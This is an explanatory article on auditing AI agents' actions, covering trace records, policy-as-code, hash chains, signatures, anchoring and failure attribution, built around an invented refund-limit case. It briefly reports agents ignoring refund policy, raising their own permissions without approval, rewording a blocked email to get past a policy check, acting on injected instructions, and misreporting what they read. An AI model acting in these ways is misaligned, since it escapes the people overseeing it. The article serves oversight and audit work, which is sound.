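# Auditing the decisions of AI agents: forensic review, policy written as code, and the governance of learning data

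## What does an autonomy auditor do?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Companies now let agents issue refunds, send messages, change customer records and run code, often without a person approving each step. An autonomy auditor examines an agent's decisions afterwards to try to establish what it did, whether it followed the company's policy, and who or what is responsible for the result. The job title is new and has no settled meaning, but the work borrows much from older fields such as financial auditing and the investigation of computer break-ins.

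In a hypothetical case, a shop's customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $500 each without a person's approval, but no customer may receive more than $1,000 in refunds a day. The agent pays one customer three refunds of $400 in a single day. Each is within the $500 limit, but together they come to $1,200, which is $200 over the daily limit.

Something similar seems to have actually happened. Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to Digital Today's retelling of a March 2026 CNBC report. The account is second-hand, so it supports little more than the claim that such cases occur. In the same article, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft said that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. In the invented Tuesday example, too, nothing crashes and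 the customer has no reason to complain.

### Agents, harnesses, tool calls and traces

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for AI systems with tools that let them take actions. The tools matter to an auditor too, because an agent with a refund tool can move money, while a chatbot without one can only misinform a customer about refunds.

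The model only turns an input into an output. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. When an agent does something wrong, the fault may be in a few lines of ordinary code, though people tend to blame "the AI".

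*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the control loop of one harness, and the invented shop's agent could work similarly. The harness first writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model, including behavioural rules, and connects the tools. It then assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a final answer, the harness delivers it. The model may instead output a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function. For a refund, the call would contain the name of the refund function, a customer number and the amount, $400. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model.

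The loop also checks whether the conversation has exceeded a set length. If it has, the harness must compact it. In a long conversation, the model may therefore be working from a shortened history, which may omit a refund from the same morning.

The trace is the time-ordered log of all this, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. An audit record is the part of the trace that a company keeps as evidence, with some added fields and protection against alteration. Even a complete trace can differ from what happened in the outside world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the three invented refunds, an auditor would want to check the trace against the shop's payment ledger,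 because a refund tool can return an error after the money has already been sent.

### Why a test before release leaves questions open

Developers do test agents before release, and the tests are useful. Anthropic's guide outlines one for a support agent that handles a refund. The graders, meaning the programs or models that score the run, check among other things that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. If the cap were raised to $500, the agent in the invented case could pass this test on each of its three refunds. The guide also advises developers to start every trial from a clean environment, because leftovers from one run distort the next. But the shop's daily limit depends on earlier refunds, which a clean environment leaves out. A tester could write a test in which the customer has already received $800 that day, but somebody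 has to think of that case first, as with every other combination of circumstances.

An agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so it may pass a task once and fail it the next time. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Even an agent with a 99.9% success rate would mishandle about ten conversations in every ten thousand. A test can estimate that rate, but it doesn't show which ten conversations went wrong or what the agent did in them.

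Conditions also change after release. According to Anthropic's account of agents in use, the model, the user and the product jointly shape how much autonomy an agent exercises, so tests before deployment cannot fully characterise it. Newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they are still monitoring it. A test of the model alone would miss these differences in how people supervise it.

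The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Anthropic's public interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. These averages are fairly reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Claude also assigned the labels, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

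Another limit of the sample is that Anthropic could analyse these calls only in isolation, because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. This matters for the refund case because each of the three invented $400 refunds is permitted on its own, and only their total is a breach.

### What happened, did it comply, and who was responsible?

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a company's agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email on behalf of the person operating it. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should have withheld. The company must then find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

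For the invented refunds, the ledger shows three payments of the same amount, which isn't enough to establish what happened. The model might have made three decisions, or it might have made one that the harness repeated after the refund tool timed out. The payments might also belong to one conversation or to three.

Compliance depends on which rule the auditor applies. Every refund satisfies the $500 limit, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will report no violation. The violation appears only in the running total, which is allowed at $800 after two refunds but not at $1,200 after the third.

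Responsibility is usually spread along a chain of people and software. The model proposed the third refund, and the harness ran it. Someone wrote the check that let it through, or forgot to write one, and someone decided to give this agent a refund tool. If the cause was a repeated call after a time-out, the model had little to do with it.

In a 2025 article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and related professions, Nirupam Samanta argues that establishing "who did what" is no longer enough and that auditors must also explain why an action occurred. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, an agent assigned to improve a system's performance raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. The auditors find no ticket or human approval, only a log entry with the explanation that the agent needed the permission to complete its task. This partly explains the action but does not authorise it, and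 an auditor who accepts it as authorisation has let the agent approve its own request.

Nian and colleagues also separate three words that people use almost interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system has it when an auditor can tell whether it broke any rules and, if it did, who or what should answer for that. Auditability is a property that engineers build into the system, so that it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of using whatever evidence exists to reconstruct the system's behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

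Nian and colleagues' main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, because they count accountability as achievable only when an auditor can reach the verdict from the record alone. In the everyday sense, the invented shop can be accountable for its $1,200 however bad its logs are, because it can admit the mistake and absorb the loss. The claim is useful as a point about timing, since an auditor who arrives on Wednesday cannot add a field that nobody recorded on Tuesday. If the log omits customer numbers, for instance, the auditor may have to report that compliance with the daily limit is undecidable from the record. Nian and colleagues therefore want auditability to be a design requirement, and they break it into five conditions, from a recoverable account of each action to a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

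They say openly that they have not completely audited any deployed system and that the three tools behind their measurements are their own. But the distinctions do not depend on those measurements, and they work well in the refund case.

### How auditing differs from monitoring, testing and blocking

Performance monitoring uses much of the same data as an audit, so the two are easy to confuse. Monitoring tracks metrics and errors in a live system, such as how long requests take, what they cost and how often calls fail. On the invented Tuesday, the dashboard would show three successful refund calls at normal speed. Anthropic's guide lists the lack of "ground truth for grading" among the weaknesses of production monitoring, meaning that there is no right answer to compare the results with. An auditor can compare the agent's decisions with the policy, but also needs evidence that an operations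 team may not notice is missing. As Nian and colleagues point out, a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still be inadequate for an audit because it leaves out approvals or the caller's identity.

Evaluation before release estimates how an agent tends to behave on prepared tasks, whereas an audit examines particular actions and their consequences. The two can also have different standards of success. In a flight-booking test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic judges that it came up with a better solution for the user. An auditor would need to determine separately whether the customer was better off and whether the agent kept to policy, and the airline might well care more about the latter.

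Nian and colleagues argue that agents still need auditing even when software can stop a bad refund before any money leaves. Stopping the refund is better than discovering it later, and they accept that blocking matters a great deal. But a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action still needs a trace, and a human override still needs a known origin. They also argue that better-behaved models would not make audits unnecessary. Many failures in deployed systems come from human approvals or from changes in tools and outside services, and even a perfectly behaved model leaves no usable evidence if the system around it keeps poor records.

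Part of the difference is what evidence is available at each stage. Before deployment, a reviewer can read the code and configuration, but there is no behaviour to examine yet. While the agent runs, the harness can observe and stop actions, but only those that pass through it. Afterwards, an auditor has the widest view and can combine evidence from several systems, but only evidence that has survived, which depends on choices other people made earlier.

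### Who does the work, and what it consists of

No professional body or standard appears to define "autonomy auditor", but there are related job titles. The career guide Vault describes an "AI auditor", who studies a system's data and algorithms for accuracy and bias and evaluates its compliance with regulations. California created a state registry for AI auditors in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI has advertised for an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self Improvement Risk)* to identify and investigate cases in which models "exhibit autonomous or agentic behavior", which is a fair part of an autonomy auditor's work.

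Inside a company, several departments divide the work. Internal audit checks the company's own controls, security investigates intrusions and misuse, model-risk staff validate the models the company relies on, and compliance looks after the rules. This division can leave some checks undone. In the invented shop, compliance may have written the $1,000 limit while security holds the logs, and nobody may be responsible for comparing them.

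The work has three parts, whoever does it. The most familiar is forensic review, which reconstructs the decisions in a particular run from the trace and from outside evidence such as the ledger. For the invented refunds, the reviewer would ask what the model had in its context when it proposed the third payment. If the context included the two earlier refunds, the model went ahead despite them; otherwise, the reviewer would ask which component should have supplied them.

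The auditor also reviews policy-as-code, which is company rules written in a formal language that a program can evaluate, test and keep under version control. The program that evaluates them, called a policy engine, receives a proposed action with its context and returns allow or deny. Here the auditor would ask whether the $1,000 limit exists in code at all, and whether the engine receives the customer's earlier refunds for that day. An engine that receives only the amount of the current request cannot apply a daily limit. The written policy may also leave open whether "a day" ends at midnight or runs for 24 hours, and whether one person with two accounts is one customer. In an article for ISACA, Samanta recommends something similar for the agent's own logic, which he would keep under version control and audit as strictly as business logic.

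The last part of the job is the control of learning pipelines and their data. It applies when a company keeps training its agent, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores complete attempts at a task (rollouts) and training makes high-scoring conduct more likely. Suppose the invented shop trains on its agent's past conversations and the grader rewards customer satisfaction. The customer who received $1,200 in refunds on Tuesday was probably satisfied, so the grader would probably score that conversation highly. The auditor would ask whether the conversation entered the training data, what score it received and who approved a grader that ignores the daily limit. The auditor would also check whether an earlier update had already made repeated refunds more common.

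## What must the record contain for a decision to be audited?

Forensic review, policy checks and the control of training data all depend on what the company recorded at the time. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the auditor's finding to the record that would support it. They write the finding as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is its context. The policy verdict, ν (nu), is either comply or violate, and r is the component or chain of components responsible. The last part, σ (sigma), is whatever protects the evidence from alteration.

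A full verdict on the invented refunds might be that the agent paid a third refund of $400 (s), in the same conversation as the first two and not as a retry (c), and so broke the $1,000 daily limit (ν). The operations team had released the refund tool without a check on the daily total (r). The log has valid signatures (σ).

### Five conditions on the record

Each part of the verdict needs its own kind of evidence, and Nian and colleagues define measurements for each. For the action, they measure the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record (the action coverage rate) and, for each recorded action, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct it that survive (record fidelity). Suppose the invented shop's log has an entry for all three refunds, so coverage is 3/3. If reconstructing a refund takes five fields (function, customer, amount, time and result) and the log keeps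 only the function and the time, fidelity is 2/5. The log then covers every refund but is nearly useless for reconstructing any of them.

Existing tools neglect context and integrity more than the other conditions. The main metric for context is lifecycle phase coverage, the share of a run's phases (such as a first attempt, a retry or an approval) that the record shows. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the email and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the block. Nian and colleagues admit that the metric cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged.

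The main metric for the policy verdict is the share of rules that a program could decide from the record. The metric covers only "structural" rules, such as one requiring prior approval for a certain tool. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer is outside the framework, because no field in the log shows whether the rule was broken.

The metric for responsibility is attribution completeness, the share of actions whose record gives the whole chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. A log that names the refund tool but not the agent that called it would score zero on the invented refunds, even if every entry were accurate.

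Integrity has a four-level scale instead of a percentage. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures. The other four conditions depend on integrity, since a detailed record is poor evidence if an interested party could have edited it.

A system counts as auditable when every metric passes a threshold the operator chooses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing it. The averages can also mislead. A shop that logs 99% of its refunds would pass most thresholds, but the missing 1% might include the refund that exceeded the limit.

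### One missing field

A check against the record can have three outcomes, which are comply, violate, and a third that Nian and colleagues call undecidable and write as ⊥. Under their Proposition 1, the outcome is ⊥ if any field the rule needs is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, however many events the log contains.

Suppose the invented shop's log records the time, amount and result of each refund but not the customer's identifier. It shows three refunds of $400 on Tuesday. One customer may have received all three, totaling $1,200, which is a violation, or three customers may have received one each, which is allowed. The log would look the same in both cases. Recording response times, model versions and another million events would not help unless the added data happened to identify the customer.

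The $500 limit on a single refund is still decidable, because checking it requires only the amount. The decidability rate for these two rules is therefore 1/2. But every other rule about individual customers is also undecidable, such as a ban on refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud.

Nian and colleagues say that this isn't a deep result. The proof is short because they define a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all in the record. That definition is sometimes too strict. If the invented shop had paid out only $900 in total on Tuesday, no customer could have received more than $1,000, even if the log didn't identify customers. The definition is also too weak to guarantee an answer. If the log named the customer for one refund but not for the other two, the proposition would no longer apply, yet the daily limit might still be impossible to check. The result is still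 a useful warning to whoever designs the log.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

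*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has a longer list of fields. For every action, it records the call the model proposed, the policy check and its version, any human approval, the command that ran and what it changed. It also records the sources the agent consulted, the versions of the code, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because that text varies between models and because providers may forbid customers to log it.

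Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the proper field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the gap may be smaller for an experienced investigator with better search terms.

### How a hash chain and a signature expose tampering

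A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different entries share one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The invented shop's log could look like this, with made-up fingerprints cut to three characters:

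| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, customer 117, refund $400 | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | 11:40, customer 117, refund $400 | 7c1 | e90 |
| 3 | 15:15, customer 117, refund $400 | e90 | 2ab |

Suppose an employee changes the amount in entry 2 to $100, so that the day's total falls to $900 and the breach disappears. An auditor recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets, say, 5d4. Entry 3 still contains e90, so the two don't match and the auditor knows somebody has altered the log. The auditor would also detect the deletion of entry 2, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose fingerprint is 7c1 rather than e90.

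A more careful employee would also replace e90 with 5d4 in entry 3 and recompute entry 3's fingerprint. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do this quickly, and the resulting chain is consistent. Digital signatures prevent this. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee cannot sign the altered entries without the secret key. Signatures do not protect against people who have that key, who may include the company's own administrators.

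The end of the log is a weak point. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and a plain hash chain exposed the tampering at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Signatures would expose an edit there, but not a deletion. In a short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a signed chain revealed changed entries and forged signatures but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the invented shop's log, the last entry is the refund that broke the limit. If it were deleted, the log would show no breach, only two validly signed refunds totalling $800.

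These protections seem to be rare in agent systems. Nian and colleagues found some form of tamper evidence in only two of the approaches they surveyed. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on agent traces and provenance and also found little reporting of tamper evidence. They collected these works by following citations from fifteen starting points and don't claim that the collection is exhaustive. A company can't fix this omission by signing old logs, because a signature protects a log only from the moment of signing.

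### Keeping a fingerprint outside the company

Anchoring means giving outsiders a recent fingerprint of the log, so that the company can't rewrite or shorten the part it covers without being found out. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder collects entries into batches of, for example, 100. It computes a fingerprint for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those fingerprints, until only one is left (a Merkle tree). It combines this fingerprint with the previous batch's and publishes only the 32-byte result, not the log's content, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

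Anchoring mainly helps to detect forked logs. Suppose the invented shop kept two versions of its log, one showing three refunds for its bank and one showing two for its auditor. Each version would be a valid chain, so checking either one alone would not reveal the fork. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, anchoring exposed all ten forks, none of which were detected without it. Anchoring also lets an outsider check the log without trusting the company or needing the parties to agree on a trusted intermediary beforehand.

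Anchoring 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, based on measured processing requirements and assumed fees. If the recorder writes one entry a second and anchors entries in batches of 100, up to 100 seconds of entries may not yet be anchored. An intruder who takes over the machine can still falsify those entries and everything the recorder writes afterwards.

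Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that uses trusted timestamps and independent witnesses, who jointly sign each checkpoint of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their recorder against any such alternative. A blockchain is easiest to justify when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. In other cases, it matters most that somebody other than the operator holds the fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires trust in the operator.

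### What an intact log cannot show

An unaltered entry may still have been false when the harness wrote it. If the refund tool reported an error after sending the money, the invented shop's log would contain a signed and correctly chained statement that the refund had failed. Anchoring would prove only that this false statement existed by a certain date.

An auditor cannot tell from an intact log whether it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, the agent broke a rule and the harness never logged it, and in the other, the agent did nothing wrong. The company submits the same signed entries in both cases, and every check succeeds. The auditor therefore cannot use the entries to prove that the agent complied, but can sometimes use them to prove a violation, since one authenticated action outside a complete list of permissions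 is enough.

*Auditable Claims* also cites a preprint that tested the same point. The experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a second log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test is small, but the result is expected, because a hash chain contains no information about events that never reached it. For refunds, the payment provider's records can usually serve as the second log.

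Numbering entries as they are captured also helps reveal deletions. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate recording programs watch five places, including calls to the model, tool calls and writes to memory, and each program numbers its own entries. If somebody removes entry 58, the jump from 57 to 59 is visible. This works only for the channels that the programs watch, so an agent that found another way to send money would leave no gap in the numbers.

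Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that future versions could run the recording software on hardware that proves to outsiders which program it is running. Outsiders would then not have to trust the operator's claim that recording was switched on, but the log would still miss actions taken by another route.

### What happens between the tool calls

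Even a complete list of tool calls may not explain a decision. In the invented case, the log might show that the agent called the refund tool a third time, but not that the harness had shortened the conversation at noon and dropped the instruction about the daily limit. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures of long-running agents start when the harness moves information between four places: the working context that the model sees, the full session history, the memory that persists between sessions, and the outside environment. The harness, not the model, writes a hash-chained record of each transfer, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

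When content enters the prompt, the record includes its source, a fingerprint, the tool call that produced it, and labels for how trustworthy and confidential it is. These labels help if, for instance, a customer's message to the invented shop contains a sentence written to look like an instruction from the manager. The harness has to attach the labels itself. In Kekatos and colleagues' replay, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

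When the harness summarises a conversation, it records which identifiers and user constraints the summary kept and which it dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. When it writes something to persistent memory, it records where the content came from, who wrote it and whether anyone verified it. For each action, it records the tool and its arguments, the content that led to the call, the approval that authorised it and how many times the harness has already used that approval. The count matters because an agent that retries or restarts can use one approval several times. In the invented shop, the count would help show whether the third refund was a new decision or a repeat.

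When a harness rolls back a run, returning it to an earlier state after a mistake, the record must show what the harness restored. It may restore the files and the conversation but not the model server's cache, which stores the results of calculations on text the server has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments by Zhang and Yang in which a cache left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. An auditor who read only the prompt would look for the cause in the wrong place. The rollback record therefore identifies which cache goes with the restored files, conversation and memory. Commercial providers often hide the cache from their customers, in which case the harness can only record its state as unknown.

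Shah and Kathrotia cite *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which found that summarising kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Systems usually did worse with summarising than without it. The study added artificial constraints to public datasets, so the rate for real customers could be quite different. Still, the consequences it describes are serious, including skipped verification steps and tool calls that the user had forbidden.

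One remedy is to extract the constraints in a separate step and pin them to the context, which preserved most of them. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents whose harness replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many programming tasks as agents given summaries, at lower cost. Shah and Kathrotia infer that rewriting the text causes the loss, not shortening it.

They tested their own design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were sound, and the other 120 each had a planted fault, in six groups of 20. The faults included hidden instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in a summary, an approval reused after a rollback and an uncleared cache. They compared their records with a log that held only tool calls and with a trace in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

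| Record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks, which don't call a model, missed only constraints lost in paraphrase. Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. They could trace only 48.3% of the faulty runs to the right step without the links that show where each piece of content came from, 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and 83.3% without the comparison of each text before and after rewriting.

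The same people chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so the scores are weaker evidence than they look. The experiment shows that these fields are enough to catch these faults. It did not estimate how often such faults occur in a real company, and Shah and Kathrotia say live systems still need testing. They also assume an honest operator and an uncompromised harness, so a company that might falsify its own records would need outside anchoring as well. The results for the removed fields seem to me the most useful part for anyone deciding what to log first.

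### Recording an action before it happens

The best time to write an audit record is often just before the action, when the harness has the full request and can still refuse it. The firewall in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), for example, pauses each tool call, extracts the text from the arguments, and checks it against 22 attack patterns and the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes the decision to a signed hash chain.

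In its developers' test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set based on documented techniques, such as hiding commands in a database query. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing an OR condition, which resembles a common attack. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

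Aegis's perfect score on 48 known attacks is weak evidence that it would catch new ones, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed patterns may miss them. Aegis also covers only the calls that pass through it. The invented refunds would probably get past the pattern scan, since nothing in the text of a $400 refund is suspicious. But the log would at least preserve the full arguments of each call, including the customer number.

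This test is also Nian and colleagues' main evidence that auditable agents are practical. Yuan and Zhao co-wrote both papers. The group's other two tools are a scanner, which found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, and a method for working out which agent wrote which text after the logs are lost. The weaknesses are only an indirect sign of poor auditability. Nian and colleagues ask for independent replication.

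Other groups have also found that logging adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per entry for their recorder, and Shah and Kathrotia measured between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer. These figures are much lower than the delay for Aegis because they exclude the time spent scanning content and contacting a separate server. All of the measurements come from prototypes, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for logging to slow an agent noticeably.

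Storage is a bigger expense. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily. Full transcripts and screenshots take additional space.

### Full records and private data

A log detailed enough to audit refunds also contains much personal data, such as names, purchases and complaints. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to collect and keep no more of it than they need. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company designs its evidence, and mention redaction, encryption and selective recording. They concede they have not shown which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. Wang and colleagues also list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem.

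Shah and Kathrotia propose recording identifiers as keyed hashes. An ordinary hash of a six-digit customer number hides very little, because anyone can hash all million possible numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so an outsider cannot do this. The same customer still gets the same hash as long as the key stays the same. An auditor of the invented shop could therefore check the daily limit by seeing that all three refunds, totaling $1,200, went to one customer, without learning who the customer was.

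This doesn't work for everything, because an auditor has to read an instruction to judge whether a summary dropped it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping such text in a separate store, with encryption or strict limits on access, and putting only a pointer and a hash in the audit record. Screenshots are harder still, because the auditor needs to see the image itself. For these, Shah and Kathrotia suggest cropping the image or blacking out personal details before storing it.

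Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry with its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can then receive three keys and read only those entries. But the recorder derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every entry in the batch.

The same arrangement complicates deletion. Destroying the key to one entry doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must destroy or replace the batch key material. The batch key comes from a master secret, so the company would presumably have to deal with that too. They don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the country, how long the company keeps the data and whether the remaining metadata still points to a person.

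Time limits on storage are the simplest protection, but they may conflict with legal duties to keep records. They can also make an agent with persistent memory harder to audit. Shah and Kathrotia say a company must keep any part of a conversation that fed into persistent memory for as long as the memory exists, or an auditor will be unable to trace a later decision to its source. If the invented shop deleted conversations after 90 days, it would also need to delete the memories that came from them, or accept that it could no longer explain some of its agent's refunds.

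## How does an auditor find what went wrong and why the agent acted?

Even with a complete and unaltered record, an auditor has to work out which entries matter, and a long run may contain thousands. It is natural to start with the outcome that somebody objects to. The auditor should write down what was wrong with it before reading the agent's own account. In the invented refund case, this might be "customer 117 received $1,200 on Tuesday, against a daily limit of $1,000". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for diagnosing failed runs that uses a similar precaution. The program derives its conditions for success from the original request alone, so nothing in the failed run can change them.

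The auditor next builds a timeline by combining the trace with outside records, such as the payment ledger and software release dates. For the invented Tuesday, the timeline would show refunds at 10:02, 11:40 and 15:15, and an entry at noon, when the harness shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction about the daily limit. The noon summary may therefore have led to the third refund, but the agent might have paid it even with the instruction in place.

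The auditor then traces what each action depended on. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an action from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false entry in memory can lead the agent to pay a refund, but doesn't justify the refund. A policy clause may justify a refund even if the agent would have paid it without reading the clause. To explain why the agent acted, an auditor needs to find the influences, whether or not they were good reasons.

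What an agent reads in one session can influence what it does in a later one. Shah and Kathrotia describe a hypothetical case in which an agent reads a web page with an embedded instruction. The page is so long that the harness summarises the conversation and loses one of the user's constraints. The agent saves some of the page to its memory, retrieves that entry in a later session and takes a prohibited action. The action would look spontaneous to an auditor who saw only the later session's trace, but an auditor who knows where each memory came from can follow it back to the web page.

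By now the auditor usually has several plausible explanations, and it helps to write down what each one predicts before looking. For the third invented refund, the list could be:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The noon summary lost the daily limit | The limit is in the model's input at 11:40 but not at 15:15 |
| The harness repeated the 11:40 refund after an error | Two refund calls follow from one model output |
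| The customer talked the agent into it | A message before 15:15 asks for an exception |
| The model ignored a limit it had been given | The limit is in the model's input at 15:15 |

An auditor may be able to rule out some of these immediately from the record. If the limit was absent at 15:15, the model didn't ignore it. But if the summary dropped the limit on the same afternoon that the customer asked for an exception, reading the log more closely will not show which of them mattered.

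### Following a claim back to its evidence

Reviewers tend to start with a claim and look for what supports it, rather than read a log from top to bottom. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) supports this by turning the log of an agent's session into a graph. Ordinary software copies the recorded messages, tool calls and results from the transcript to form the bottom layer. A language model groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspection or validation. It also adds labelled arrows to show, for example, that an action "uses" a file and "produces" a table, or that a result "supports" a claim.

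Suppose the invented shop's agent had noted in the customer's file that the third refund was within policy. A reviewer could follow the arrows back from that claim and find only a check against the $500 limit. No arrow would lead to the two earlier refunds, which would suggest that nobody had compared the total with the daily limit.

Kim and colleagues give two worked examples, both with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent analysed air-quality readings. Its script first failed because an optional piece of software was missing, and the graph connected this failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final plot. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a programming library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked up how the library handles missing nodes, added a guard and tested that too. The graph shows these two stages separately, which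 the finished code does not, so a reviewer can tell which test covered which behaviour.

The examples show that the method can produce a usable graph of a real session. Neither example involved a breach of policy or a disputed decision, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how many links were correct or whether the graph helped reviewers work faster or better. They acknowledge that the model may group or link records wrongly, and they leave it to future work to check whether the same session would produce the same graph twice. They call the graph an aid to auditing, not a source of truth. An auditor could reasonably use it to decide which entries to read, but should base the finding on the entries themselves.

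### Finding the step that caused the failure

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a precise definition for systems in which several agents take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace a mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, let the later steps follow from the correction, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

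Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the definition selects the earliest.

Choosing the earliest point is a convention, and it affects who gets the blame. In the invented case, either a better summary at noon or a better decision at 15:15 might have prevented the third refund. The definition would select the summary. That suits an engineer looking for something to repair, but a compliance officer may care more about the last point when somebody could have stopped the payment.

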